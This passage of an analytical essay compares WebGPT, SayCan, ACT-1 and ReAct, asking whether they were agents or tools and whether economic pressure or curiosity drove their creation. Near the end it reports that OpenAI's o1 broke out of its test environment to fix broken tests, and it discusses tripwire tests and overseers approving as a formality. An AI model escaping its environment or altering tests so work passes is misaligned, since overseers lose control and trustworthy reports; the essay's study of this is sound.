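The reasoning is that a skill moves the job forward only if it is the right one and the robot manages to perform it. The robot carried out the highest-scoring skill, the software added that skill's description to the prompt, and the process repeated until the highest-scoring option was "done".

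The project's website shows a case in which the language model preferred "pick up the sponge" before the robot had found one. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Skill | Useful next step? | Will it succeed? | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

PaLM rates "pick up the sponge" as the most likely sentence, but when no sponge is in reach, its score is only about a tenth of the score for "find a sponge". Once the robot is in front of the sponge, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.85. If PaLM now rates that step at 0.80, its score is 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68, and the robot reaches for the sponge.

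To teach the robot its skills, the team collected 68,000 demonstrations with 10 robots over 11 months, according to *Towards Helpful Robots*, Google's summary of the project (Ichter and Hausman, 2022). It added 12,000 successful attempts the robots made on their own. The robot learned its movements by imitating these examples, because imitation worked better than reinforcement learning at that stage. Reinforcement learning, mostly in a simulator, produced the value function. Reinforcement learning therefore mattered more to SayCan than to WebGPT or ReAct, but mainly for judging which actions were possible.

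### SayCan's results in two kitchens

The team tested SayCan on 101 instructions that required anywhere from a single skill to more than ten in a row. The team drew ideas for the instructions from online workers and people who used the kitchen. Three raters judged whether each plan was right and, from a video, whether the robot had done what the instruction asked. At least two had to agree. The first tests took place in a mock kitchen where the robot had trained, and later ones in a real office kitchen.

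The table gives percentages for some of the groups of instructions. The planning figures come from the mock kitchen.

| Instructions | Number | Planned without value function | Planned with it | Executed, mock kitchen | Executed, real kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill | 15 | 73 | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| Dependent on the robot's situation | 11 | 18 | 64 | 55 | 55 |
| From online workers and kitchen users | 15 | 67 | 87 | 87 | 60 |
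| Many skills in a row | 15 | 67 | 73 | 47 | 47 |
| All 101 | 101 | 67 | 84 | 74 | 60 |

The value function helped most when the right plan depended on the robot's situation, as when someone asks for a can on the counter and the robot is already holding it. Overall it cut planning errors from 33% to 16%, which Ichter and Hausman fairly describe as halving them. The gain was smaller against another version without a value function, in which PaLM wrote a plan freely and software matched each step to the most similar skill. That version planned 26% of the instructions incorrectly.

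A buyer would care most about the 60% of jobs that the robot completed in the real kitchen. Even that rate could save a person some time. If a job takes a person t minutes, checking the robot's work takes c minutes, and the person redoes the 40% of jobs that fail, then the person spends an average of c + 0.4t minutes per job. This is less than t whenever checking takes less than 60% of the time the job does. Fetching a drink easily meets this condition, because anyone can see whether the drink has arrived. But the calculation leaves out the price of the robot and the trouble of cleaning up after it.

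Long jobs would save the most labour, but the robot completed them less than half the time. PaLM often stopped too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. In a separate test of 21 requests involving drawers, PaLM planned every one correctly, but the robot completed only 33% of them because it was bad at handling drawers.

When the team replaced FLAN, an older and smaller language model, with PaLM, the same robot's rate of successful executions rose from 61% to 74%. Ichter and Hausman hoped that robotics could now benefit from the rapid progress in language models. An investor could have read the result as a sign that the same hardware would become more valuable every year.

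### The closure of Everyday Robots

The robots came from Everyday Robots, which had started inside X, the laboratory for the most ambitious ideas of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Brøndmo (2021), the head of Everyday Robots, announced in *Everyday Robots Are (Slowly) Leaving the Lab* that it was leaving X to expand its trials. More than 100 prototypes were already sorting rubbish and wiping tables in Google's offices. He wrote that "building cool robot technology is not an end in itself" and that he wanted robots to be as useful in people's physical lives as computers had become in their digital lives, though he admitted that this was a long way off.

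SayCan was even further from being a product than the robots that wiped tables. Everyday Robots said it was testing the technology only in the lab and applying it only to prototypes.

In January 2023 Alphabet announced about 12,000 job cuts. A month later, Wessling (2023), in *Alphabet closes Everyday Robots among layoffs*, relayed a Wired report that Everyday Robots was one of the few projects to close in the cuts. The unit employed more than 200 people and had apparently never begun selling anything, though its robots had done some cleaning for Alphabet. The staff were there to develop the robots rather than supervise them, but with roughly two employees for every robot, the project was far from saving labour overall. Morris (2023), in *Alphabet’s layoffs include robots that cleaned its cafeteria*, adds that the prototype that could fetch food was far from ready for consumers.

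A former employee told Wired that the team could not decide whether it was doing advanced research or developing a commercial product. So both the pressure explanation and the curiosity explanation had supporters inside the organisation that supplied SayCan's robots. Axios' *The slow road to smart robots* (2024) reports a related disagreement among Google's robotics experts. Some thought combining machine learning with hand-written instructions would bring the best short-term results. Others, including Google's co-founder Larry Page, wanted robots that could work out a whole task from a general request, because they thought only that was worthy of such an ambitious project. Someone mainly interested in early sales would have chosen the combined approach.

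The closure is evidence against strong demand in the short term. Ten months after the SayCan paper, Alphabet needed to save money, and it did not spare a robot that could follow spoken-style requests. But it kept some of the work, evidently because it still expected robots to be worth something eventually. Press reports said that Google Research would take over some of the staff and technology, while according to X's *Everyday Robots*, the technology went to DeepMind's robotics group, where it still contributes to work toward products.

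Brøndmo thinks so too. In 2024, Axios quoted him calling robots with AI "an enormous economic opportunity". But he had also come to believe that training them for more than narrow tasks would take many thousands of robots, perhaps millions, gathering data in the real world. He argued that work on this scale needs more patience than venture capitalists have usually had. As the project's former head, he has an obvious interest in blaming impatience rather than the idea, but the number of robots he thought necessary may also explain why a company short of money would stop.

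### What Adept showed of ACT-1

Acting in software was much cheaper than acting in a kitchen, because ACT-1 needed no robot arm and could work with programs that businesses already used. Adept connected the model to a Chrome extension that gave it a simplified representation of the visible part of a web page, in a form meant to suit many different sites. The model then chose how to act on the page's buttons, text boxes and other elements, and it could click, type or scroll.

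The September 2022 announcement shows ACT-1 carrying out a typed request over many steps, working in a spreadsheet, combining several programs, and looking up information it lacked. In another demonstration, a person corrects a mistake once and the model then gets the task right. The announcement includes no benchmark scores or error rates.

Adept claimed that one sentence could replace ten or more clicks in Salesforce, but this counts the user's actions, not their time. Suppose ten clicks take 20 seconds and typing the sentence takes 10. The user saves 10 seconds if they can then turn to other work. But if the model takes 30 seconds and the user has to watch it for mistakes, the task takes 40 seconds, twice as long as clicking. Such a delay was a real possibility in 2022, since Adept acknowledged "a lot of room to make it faster".

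Accuracy matters even more. If each click is right with probability p and one wrong click spoils the task, a ten-click task succeeds with probability p¹⁰. At 98% per click, that is about 82%, so nearly one task in five would fail. At 99.9%, about one in a hundred would. A few videos of successful tasks could come from either system, but a company could let only the more accurate one work unsupervised on its customer records.

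Still, the Salesforce task is the kind of task Gwern's argument is about. If a tool only listed the ten clicks, the user would still have to make them. An assistant that asked for approval before each click would replace ten clicks with ten approvals. Nearly all the value comes from letting the software act unsupervised, provided it is accurate enough.

### What Adept's investors expected

Adept introduced itself to the public in April 2022 with $65 million from investors led by the venture capital firms Greylock and Addition. In Greylock's announcement, *A Human-Centric Path to AGI*, Motamedi (2022) wrote that models such as GPT-3 were excellent at understanding and generating text but "can't act". He expected Adept's system to submit expense reports and produce charts using the software people already had. Motamedi was promoting his own investment, so his post is useful only as evidence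 of what Greylock hoped, not of what customers wanted.

Those hopes for a return came early enough to help bring ACT-1 about. Adept received the investment, about $7 million for each of its nine team members, almost five months before it showed ACT-1 to the public. Of the four systems, ACT-1 therefore has the clearest connection to economic pressure.

But the investors were betting on more than software that acts. Motamedi also called the plan the most tractable path to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work, and he stressed the founders' record. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar had helped invent the transformer, the kind of neural network that GPT-3 and PaLM are based on. In 2022, investors might have backed the founders whatever they chose to build.

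The founders also had mixed motives, both research and commercial. Adept defined general intelligence as the ability to do anything a person can do in front of a computer, so an assistant for Salesforce was also a step in its research programme. Parmar told Fortune (2022) that Google set up its AI research to improve existing products rather than to create new kinds. At Adept, she said, "we can have both research and product together."

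In March 2023, Adept (2023) announced a much larger round of $350 million, led by the venture firms General Catalyst and Spark Capital, to turn its work into products, train models and hire people. Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia, and the investment arms of Workday and Atlassian also took part. Workday and Atlassian sell the kind of software Adept's model was meant to operate, so they had some idea which tasks their customers found tedious. Forbes, citing anonymous sources, reported that the investment valued Adept at $1 billion or more.

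Adept's funding came too late to explain why anyone built the systems of 2021 and 2022. By then ChatGPT had also been out for more than three months and had drawn money to many kinds of AI companies. *AI startup Adept has been in talks with Microsoft, sources say* (Garfinkle and Goldman, 2024) notes that Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI, whose best-known product mostly wrote text for people to read. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI was older and already had a hugely popular product, but it means that Adept's funding cannot show that investors would pay extra for a system because it acted.

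### Adept's search for customers

In July 2022 Parmar told Fortune that Adept planned to have a basic product in customers' hands within months. When Adept announced its funding eight months later, a partner at Spark Capital was still looking forward to the launch of its "initial products". Garfinkle and Goldman reported that by June 2024 Adept had struggled to find major commercial customers. It may have had smaller ones, but its software had not become the everyday office assistant its investors had imagined.

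Vaswani and Parmar had left Adept in late 2022 to found another start-up, Essential AI, which also aimed to build agents for businesses. They evidently still believed in the idea, though they may have lost confidence in Adept.

At the end of June 2024, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and several other founders and employees. It also licensed some of Adept's technology. Adept had raised more than $410 million by then, according to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024). LinkedIn listed about 100 employees at Adept, and Amazon told GeekWire that around 20 would remain. Adept said that building both its own general models and a product for businesses would have meant spending too much time raising money.

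A sceptic could read this as a sign that few businesses wanted the agent Adept offered. The Information argued instead that selling AI is hard for a company without many existing customers, because companies that have them are quickly adding the newest AI to their products. If so, Adept's problem was its competitors. A third possibility is that businesses wanted what Adept demonstrated, but the software could not yet do it reliably. Without error rates, outsiders can't distinguish this explanation from the other two.

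Amazon's stated reasons favour the second or third explanation. Rohit Prasad, the executive in charge, wrote to employees that the licence would speed up Amazon's plans for "digital agents that can automate software workflows". Amazon, a large company with many business customers, thought agents were worth paying for, but it was betting on future sales, and a start-up had already spent two years finding out how hard agents were to sell.

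### From prototypes to products

WebGPT's approach was the first to reach paying users. In March 2023 OpenAI announced a plugin that let ChatGPT search the web with Bing and read pages in a text-based browser, much as WebGPT had. In May it began offering browsing to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month. It turned the feature off in July because ChatGPT sometimes reproduced the full text of a web page when a user asked for it, and restored browsing in September.

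Those dates make it hard to say what people were paying for. OpenAI had been selling the subscription since February, before browsing was available, and kept selling it during the nearly three months when browsing was switched off. Subscribers also got a better language model, GPT-4. Some of them no doubt valued browsing highly, but we can't tell how many from the price of the whole package.

ReAct was a published method, not a product, and anyone with access to a language model could use it. LangChain, a free library for writing software based on language models, was released in the same month as the paper, and its developers soon added ReAct. This made it easy for companies to try their own agents. ReAct's adoption in LangChain is good evidence of interest among programmers, but free downloads are weak evidence of what their customers would pay for.

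SayCan did not become a product, and Adept found no large market for ACT-1 before Amazon hired its founders. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT Agent, an assistant for similar tasks, until 2025. According to The Information, the number of paying ChatGPT users who used it each week fell from four million to under one million within a few months.

The first of these approaches to succeed with the public was a system that looked things up and gave the user an answer to read. This doesn't fit a simple version of the economic argument. If buyers prefer systems that get things done, the robot or the office assistant should have been in greatest demand. The lookup system probably succeeded first because its mistakes do less harm. A user can ignore a bad answer, but someone has to find and correct a wrong entry in a customer database. Gwern's exception for agents that are much worse than tools matters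 a good deal in this period.

### Hopes, payments and savings by the end of 2022

By the end of 2022, investors certainly expected demand for systems that act. Adept had raised $65 million, and Alphabet was still funding Everyday Robots in the hope that general-purpose robots would one day be useful enough to sell.

There is no sign that customers had paid for any of the four systems by then. People did pay for language models that gave advice. In June 2022, for example, the software company GitHub began charging individual programmers $10 a month for Copilot, which suggests code for them to accept or reject. Copilot is therefore a tool by the definition used here, and it had customers before ACT-1 appeared.

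However, businesses had for years been paying for software that acts. Companies such as UiPath sell programs that follow a script to click through forms and copy figures from one system to another. Their customers want the work done without having to approve every click. ACT-1 was meant to do similar work from a plain request instead of a script. So the demand that Gwern described was real and older than GPT-3, but buyers in 2022 lacked a language model dependable enough to meet it.

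The saving from removing a person is the hardest of the three to find. None of the four teams published a comparison of the time, cost and damage from mistakes when the same system did the same tasks with and without human approval. WebGPT comes closest to replacing human labour, because it did the demonstrators' job slightly better than they did. But hardly anyone who asks a question on Reddit would have paid somebody to spend 15 minutes answering it, so WebGPT didn't save them a wage.

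Removing the human overseer would probably have saved little time. In Gwern's example, a trading firm gains from dismissing its overseer because its software is much faster than a person. But suppose ACT-1 took four seconds over each click and a person took one second to approve it. Removing the person would cut the time from five seconds to four, making the work only 1.25 times as fast. In 2022 the model was slower than the person checking it and more likely to make mistakes, so a company lost little by keeping that person. Adept's backers were investing in a saving they expected once the models improved.

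## Were these systems agents or still tools?

Some observers doubt that the systems of 2021 and 2022 were agents. On their view, GPT-3 and PaLM remained tools that predicted text, and only the ordinary software around them acted. If so, engineers had attached a tool to other software rather than turned it into an agent.

SayCan is a good example of this view. Ahn and colleagues framed planning as a conversation in which a user asks, "How would you bring me a coke can?" and the model replies with a numbered list of steps. Taken literally, that is a request for advice. PaLM scored the possible next steps, much as Karnofsky thought a tool should, and the team saw it as a benefit that people could see how likely the model rated each alternative. A separate line of code then made the robot carry out the chosen skill.

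After each skill, the software added the skill's description to PaLM's prompt, but nothing about whether it had worked. If the robot knocked the can over instead of picking it up, the prompt would still list "pick up the coke can" as a completed step, and PaLM would probably rate "bring it to you" highly. Only the value function, which used the robot's camera, could take the accident into account.

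### Barak's forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives the most developed version of this view in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023). He thinks people expect intelligence and agency to increase together because they did in human evolution. He compares intelligence to strength. The strongwoman Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300 kg yoke for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak is much weaker, but with a forklift he could lift more than she can. If we measure strength by what someone can do, it belongs to the whole system of person and machine, and a machine with no aims can supply most of it.

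Barak suggests that GPT models could supply intelligence in the same way. Many problems amount to continuing a text. For example, one could give a model a year of physics papers and ask it to predict the next one. Barak would call the model a general problem-solver, not an agent, however well it did this. The agent using it might be a person or another AI that engineers had made from the same model by prompting or further training.

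When readers asked him about Gwern's essay, Barak answered that he was not defending the position Gwern attacks. He accepts that people will build agents and find them useful, and he doesn't claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits. But he thinks tools and agents specialise more than they compete. If a program traded shares using GPT-4, he expects the text predictor would use 99.9% of the computing power and the parts that make the program an agent would use the rest.

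His reason is that predicting recorded text allows far more training than acting does. A model can process stored text as fast as the computers allow, but a model that learns by acting has to wait for results. Barak imagines a training run of 3.6 trillion steps. If each step required a one-second action, the run would take about 114,000 years. A million copies acting at once could finish in six weeks, but a million robots would cost far more than stored text, and their mistakes would break things.

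The four systems largely support Barak's view that most of an agent's intelligence can come from an existing model. Nakano and colleagues call the use of already trained models crucial to WebGPT, because GPT-3 could already understand a passage and compose an answer. The demonstrations mainly had to teach it to use the browser. ReAct's main experiments used PaLM unchanged, and PaLM also planned for SayCan's robot, so the same model worked for two quite different agents. Barak expects more of this. If most of an agent's intelligence comes from a model that anyone can use, he thinks a world of many agents with competing objectives is more likely than one dominated by a single agent. He adds that this might not be any safer.

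But a small share of the computing power can make a large difference. Teaching GPT-3 to browse took very little training compared with its original training, yet browsing clearly improved its answers to trivia questions. Barak's 99.9% is also a rough figure from 2023, before OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when to use its tools. Gwern claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools, and Barak claims that most of an agent's intelligence will come from a tool. These claims are compatible, since a model that gets nearly all its ability from learning to predict text may still need to look up recent news.

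### Who is driving?

A forklift's driver decides where it goes. In an action loop, the driver is replaced by simple code that carries out any valid command the model produces. In WebGPT, the choice of search therefore depended on how GPT-3 continued the text. Running a search required both the model to produce the command and the software to execute it.

So if anything here was an agent, it was the combination of model and software. Barak's own reasoning supports this. If strength belongs to the person and the forklift together, agency can belong to the model and the software together, even if neither would be an agent alone. One of his readers gave the example of social insects, which coordinate to go to war, raise livestock and choose the best of several nest sites, though no individual insect is especially clever.

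Another reader granted that training a model to predict text mostly gives it intelligence rather than agency, but said people can "very easily" turn the resulting system into an agent and are under competitive pressure to do so. This is enough for Gwern's prediction, which is about what people will do with their tools and doesn't depend on whether the neural network changes in the process.

Gwern goes further and denies any sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment. He points out that Google Maps only displays routes, but many drivers follow them and so change the traffic. If the program sends each driver down the quickest street, it may make the whole area slower. He calls the drivers "appendages" of the tool. He is right that advice can have such effects, but by this standard almost any influential source of advice, even a weather forecast, would be an agent. The important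 difference is that a driver can refuse a route, while WebGPT's software executed every valid command.

### Drexler's services

The engineer Eric Drexler offers a different reason to expect tools to last. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each of which does a limited task and then stops. One service might translate a document, and another might help develop new services. A customer who wants a translation doesn't need a system that pursues its own goals. Gwern summarises the report as arguing that narrow tools will win out economically despite the benefits of agency.

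Drexler and Gwern disagree less than this suggests, because a service can also act. A robot that mops the floor on request and then stops provides a service in Drexler's sense. It is also an agent in Karnofsky's sense, since nobody approves each movement. SayCan and ACT-1 in Salesforce worked in much the same way, so they are compatible with both forecasts. Drexler also does not predict that people will refrain from building agents. He has since written that dangerous ones could emerge fairly easily, and perhaps unavoidably.

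The idea that the successful systems would be narrow has fared worse. GPT-3 and PaLM were general models that engineers adapted to particular jobs. In an April 2023 comment on *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, JP Addison thought both sides had been "fairly wrong". Addison said single systems had proved useful for many more things than supporters of tool AI expected, but were also "extremely non-agentic". This was a surprise to Addison, who would have expected such general ability to require agency.

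### The missing drive

Another reader, in a discussion of Seth Herd's *AGI isn’t just a technology* (2023), felt the same surprise and drew a harsher conclusion. This reader had followed the argument about tools and agents since Karnofsky raised it and had been almost convinced that tools would become agents, but saw "a very surprising lack of agency" in language models. As far as the reader knew, nobody who worried about AI had predicted such a gap between intelligence and agency, so the reader found their other warnings harder to trust.

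The writer whose reply ends "Exactly as predicted" insists that language models have "an enormous amount of agency", arguing that they write plans without being asked and learned entirely from text by people, who are agents. This is close to Gwern's own remark about GPT-3.

Learning from people's text helps explain why the models needed so little extra training to act. Six worked examples were enough to get PaLM to search Wikipedia, presumably because it had already learned much about how people look for facts. But a model can learn how agents behave without acquiring any particular agent's aims. A model trained on thousands of letters from landlords and tenants can continue either side of a rent dispute, depending on the prompt.

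The reply's claim that language models can control robots "without any training whatsoever" is also exaggerated. PaLM needed no further training for SayCan, but the robot learned its skills from tens of thousands of demonstrations.

The sceptical reader answered that a model will use tools if people provide them, but has no noticeable drive to change the world to its liking. Another participant took this to mean that language models weren't trying to get out of the box. The sceptic thought even this understated the matter, because the models "react to stimuli, then go silent again" and don't care about the box or anything else.

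This is a fairly accurate description of WebGPT, whose only memory of earlier steps was a written summary. If someone had replaced the question in the summary halfway through, nothing in the system would have resisted the change, and the next command would probably have served the new question. ReAct was similarly easy to redirect. Yao and colleagues report, as an advantage, that a person can correct its behaviour as it works by editing one of its written thoughts.

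Herd agreed that language models were "marvelously non-agentic", but didn't think this counted against the prediction. The claim that agency is an advantage allows for other kinds of progress, and implies only that people will add agency to whatever new systems they have. Herd is right about Gwern's argument, which is mainly about what people will choose to build. The sceptic's complaint is a stronger objection to the view that intelligence brings drives with it.

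*Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* also answers that complaint. AI systems were still bad at long tasks, such as a large and novel engineering project or a series of books with plenty of foreshadowing, and they showed little behaviour that looked like wanting. The post treats these as almost the same fact, because a system that completes a long project has to keep working towards a distant result when something goes wrong, and we would naturally describe this as wanting the result. On this account, the lack of drive in 2022 was to be expected from systems that did short tasks, and it is weak evidence about later ones.

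One contributor to the same thread as Addison set a limit of five years, after which a continued lack of drive would count against the prediction. The contributor would admit to having been "very wrong" if the best systems were still basically autocomplete by then, unable to learn as they went or take a long series of actions without people, and if this was not because people had agreed to hold back. Systems have already moved some way from autocomplete. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This showed initiative in choosing a method, though o1 was still working on a task that people had given it.

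### The four systems compared

Much of the disagreement comes from treating agency as a single property, so the table separates it into six questions. The ACT-1 column relies on Adept's demonstrations.

| | WebGPT | SayCan | ACT-1 | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The user, by asking a question | The user, by making a request | The user, by typing a request | The user, by giving it a question or task |
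| Who chooses the steps? | The model | PaLM and the value function, from a list of skills | The model | The model |
| Does a person approve each step? | No | No | No | No, but a person can edit its thoughts |
| What lasting effects can it have? | Very few, since it can only search and follow links | It can move or spill real objects | It can change real business records | None on Wikipedia, and its house and shop are simulated |
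| How many steps does it take? | At most 100 commands | From one skill to more than ten | More than ten clicks in one example | At most 7 for a question and 5 for checking a claim |
| Does it learn from results? | Only within a task, through the summary | Only within a task, through the camera | One correction helped in a demonstration, but Adept did not explain how | Only within a task, through the prompt |

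In all four systems, people supplied the goal and software chose the steps. The systems differed most in how much damage a mistake could do. WebGPT had access to the live web during both training and use, but Nakano and colleagues thought the risk of it exploiting the side effects of its actions was very low because it could only search and follow existing links. They acknowledged that a sufficiently capable system might find a way to widen such narrow access, citing Max Harms's novel *Crystal Society*, but judged WebGPT to be far less capable than that.

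The WebGPT paper suggested tripwire tests as one precaution for more capable models, which it said should face a heavier burden of proof. These tests give a model an opportunity to misbehave and alert the developers if it does, ideally while the model is still too weak to cause much trouble. ACT-1 could already type into forms on web pages, a kind of access that OpenAI had withheld from WebGPT. A model that fills in forms can delete a customer's record by mistake, without any plan to escape its limits.

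Yao and colleagues limited ReAct to seven steps on HotpotQA questions and five on FEVER claims because they found that more steps did not improve its answers. Fewer than 1% of its correct HotpotQA answers took all seven steps, and only 1.3% of its correct FEVER verdicts took all five. If it had not found the answer by then, it was usually stuck. These tasks were very short compared with the engineering projects that make people worry about agents.

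Nobody approved WebGPT's searches, but somebody read its answer and decided what to do with it, which is the arrangement Karnofsky recommended. That safeguard depends on how carefully people read. Nakano and colleagues warned that references make WebGPT's answers look more authoritative, and that people tend to rely too much on automated advice. In Gwern's example of American military drones, pressure of work was gradually leading the people who were supposed to exercise control to give approval as a formality. A system can therefore become more of an agent without any change to its software, because its users stop checking what it does.

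### The test Gwern's essay needs

Under Karnofsky's test, a program is an agent if it executes the action it has calculated to be best rather than displaying it for a person. SayCan fits this description closely, because its published algorithm includes an instruction to execute the highest-scoring skill. ACT-1 is also an agent by this test, as is ReAct when it shops or does chores in simulated worlds.

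WebGPT is harder to classify, as is ReAct when it answers questions. Both carried out searches that nobody had approved, so they were agents in how they gathered information, but their output was an answer for a person to read. Karnofsky had also allowed a tool to have a fixed set of safe actions, such as search queries, so he could reasonably have called both systems tools.

Under a stricter test, a system is an agent only if it pursues lasting goals of its own, and none of the four did. WebGPT, SayCan and ReAct carried nothing over from one task to the next, so no goal could outlast the user's request. Adept did not explain what ACT-1 retained from a correction, but even if it learned to carry out requests better, that would not give it a goal of its own. The sceptic who found no "want" in language models was applying something like this test, and was right about the systems of 2021 and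 2022.

Gwern's economic argument requires only that a system be an agent by Karnofsky's test. A trading firm saves its overseer's time as soon as the software places orders by itself, whether or not the software wants anything. Gwern's performance argument has a weaker requirement, that the system choose what to look up or compute, so it would apply to WebGPT even if we called WebGPT a tool.

Elsewhere in the essay, Gwern describes a stronger kind of agency. He writes of agents that "act on their own and meta-learn", meaning that they also learn how to learn, and none of the four systems was shown doing that. He also worries that a planner inside a powerful system might develop dangerous drives, and he adds that agents will want more agency. Those claims require something closer to lasting goals, but they are about what agents might become, and the prediction that people would turn tools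 into agents doesn't depend on them. By the weaker test that this prediction requires, SayCan and ACT-1 were agents, and WebGPT was one only while it searched.

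## What evidence would separate economic pressure from curiosity?

An engineer who hopes to sell an assistant and a researcher who wonders whether GPT-3 can use a search engine would both start by connecting a language model to a browser. The economic pressure and curiosity explanations therefore both predict that somebody would do this, so the fact that somebody did is poor evidence for either. Better evidence would be something common when economic advantage drives the work and rare when it doesn't.

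### How much a demonstration should change one's mind

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another:

likelihood ratio = P(observation | pressure) / P(observation | curiosity).

Multiplying the prior odds of the pressure explanation by this ratio gives the updated odds, so a ratio of 1 changes nothing. The table below is for someone who starts out undecided, at 50%, and all its probabilities are invented.

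| Observation | Probability under pressure | Probability under curiosity | Likelihood ratio | Belief in pressure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory publishes a demonstration | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| No laboratory publishes one for years | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Investors commit money before any demonstration | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 | 75% |
| No investor does so | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 33% |

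A published demonstration moves the belief by about one percentage point, while years without one would have moved it by 17 points in the other direction. Gwern's prediction could therefore have failed badly in 2021 and 2022, but its success was so likely in any case that it is weak evidence about why people built these systems.

Funding is more informative when it comes before a demonstration, because an impressive demonstration attracts investors whatever made the researchers build it. Adept raised its $65 million before it showed ACT-1, and it is the only one of the four cases with such early funding. Even so, the ratio of 3 assumes that investors seldom back such a company just because they admire its founders. If they did so 40% of the time, the ratio would fall to 1.5 and the belief in economic pressure would rise only to 60%. Adept's funding is also weak evidence about why OpenAI built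 WebGPT.

The calculation treats economic pressure and curiosity as rival explanations, but a team can have both motives. When it does, the better question is whether the team would have done the work with no prospect of a return, and the same kinds of evidence help answer it.

### The groups that left their models alone

A demonstration is such weak evidence partly because so many people could have made one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 groups had the means to connect a language model to a browser. Each has a 10% chance of doing it if only curiosity is at work, and a 30% chance if there is economic pressure too. The chance that at least one group does it is

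1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96% under curiosity, and 1 − 0.7³⁰ ≈ 100% under pressure.

Pressure makes every single group three times as likely to act, yet the likelihood ratio for "somebody did it" is only about 1.04.

The number of groups that held back is much more useful. If k groups built such a system and m did not, and they decided independently, the likelihood ratio is

(0.3 / 0.1)ᵏ × (0.7 / 0.9)ᵐ.

With four builders and four abstainers, this ratio is about 30, which strongly favours pressure. With four builders and 26 abstainers, it is about 0.12, which favours curiosity by more than eight to one. So the same four systems can support either conclusion, depending on how many groups abstained.

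People who cite the four systems as confirmation generally overlook the language models that had no tools. *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (Komeili, Shuster and Weston, 2021) names two leading chatbots of 2020, Google's Meena and Facebook's BlenderBot, that relied entirely on facts absorbed in training. But Facebook gave BlenderBot's successor a search engine in 2021, and Google's LaMDA could look things up by January 2022, so these two models are not examples of companies that went without tools. A group that tried to add tools, failed and published nothing would also look as if it had never tried.

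A fair count would list everyone who had access to a large language model in 2021 and record which of them connected it to any outside tool.

### Earlier systems that acted

Researchers had already spent decades building software agents when Gwern's essay appeared. *Generalist Virtual Agents* (2024), a survey, cites information-retrieval agents from 1997 and 2002. *User-Like Bots for Cognitive Automation* (2023) assesses whether eleven agents and designs for imitating human thought could work with software much as a person does. Only IDA, a program that was already more than twenty years old and interacted with the outside world by email, met all the criteria.

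OpenAI's World of Bits, a web project that its researchers later dropped for a few years, continued this line of work. Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) gave a research motive for it in *World of Bits*. Reinforcement learning had advanced quickly in simulated games, but games lack the variety of things people make for their own use, such as websites. The team therefore had agents do web tasks with a keyboard and mouse, and saved the web traffic so that others could repeat the experiments offline. Agents trained by imitation and reinforcement learning managed a range of tasks, but the team concluded that the gap between agents and people "remains large", a passage quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*.

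A year later, *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) explained one reason for the gap. In a task such as booking a flight or replying to an email, one mistake can make the attempt fail. An agent learning by trial and error may therefore never succeed, and without a success it has nothing to learn from.

This history is why the invented table gives a demonstration a 90% chance under curiosity. Researchers had tried to make software use the web when it could barely read a page, so they were almost certain to try again with GPT-3. The history also makes the first part of Gwern's prediction less bold, but it doesn't fully match the prediction, which was that people would turn tools into agents. These early agents did not start out as tools. The researchers of 2017 may also have had some hope of a product alongside their research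 motive, since many people would pay to avoid the chore of booking flights.

Facebook's search-using chatbot of July 2021 also makes WebGPT less remarkable. Komeili and colleagues wanted chatbots to make up fewer facts and to have information about events after their training, such as last night's football scores. To collect examples, they paired up crowdworkers and let one of each pair search the web during the conversation. In 9,633 conversations, that person searched on about 85% of turns and needed only 1.19 queries on average, so limiting a chatbot to one search per reply was not a serious handicap.

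The chatbot did better when it wrote its own search queries than when it had no search or when software retrieved passages from a stored collection. This is close to the comparison missing from the WebGPT paper. But the chatbot's queries went to Bing, which ranks pages very well, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of letting the chatbot choose what to search for.

Facebook's reasons fit Gwern's performance argument, since the team gave its chatbot a search engine to get better answers. Those reasons are not evidence of commercial pressure, and the team also released its models and data, which a company expecting to profit from them soon might not have done. By contrast, *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge* (2022), which builds on the Facebook work, notes that neither WebGPT nor a similar system by Lazaridou and colleagues was openly available. A company under commercial pressure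 is slightly more likely to withhold a model, but a company may also withhold one because it fears misuse.

Somebody would very probably have built something like WebGPT even if OpenAI had not, because Facebook's team, LaMDA's and Lazaridou's were all giving language models a way to look things up.

### Observations that would tell them apart

Five kinds of observation should be considerably more common under economic pressure than under curiosity.

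| Observation | Why pressure makes it likelier | Position at the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Work continues after the novelty has gone | Curious people move on once they have an answer | Too early to tell, as WebGPT was only a year old |
| Customers pay for work done unattended | Buyers want the result, however dull the task | No sign of this for the four systems |
| Firms remove approval steps | Waiting for approval costs an operator time and wages | Little to remove, as none of the four needed approval for each step |
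| Firms that abstain lose ground | Rivals with agents become faster or cheaper | No language-model agent had sold well enough to hurt a rival |
| Development continues despite known harm | Stopping costs money or market share | No serious harm known from the four |

Almost none of this evidence existed in 2022. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 can test Gwern's general claims that economic advantage drives the change from tools to agents and that agents will displace tools, but it can't establish why anyone built WebGPT. A large market for agents in 2026 makes it only slightly more likely that people at OpenAI foresaw one in 2021, because ChatGPT transformed the business in between.

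### Continued effort and paying customers

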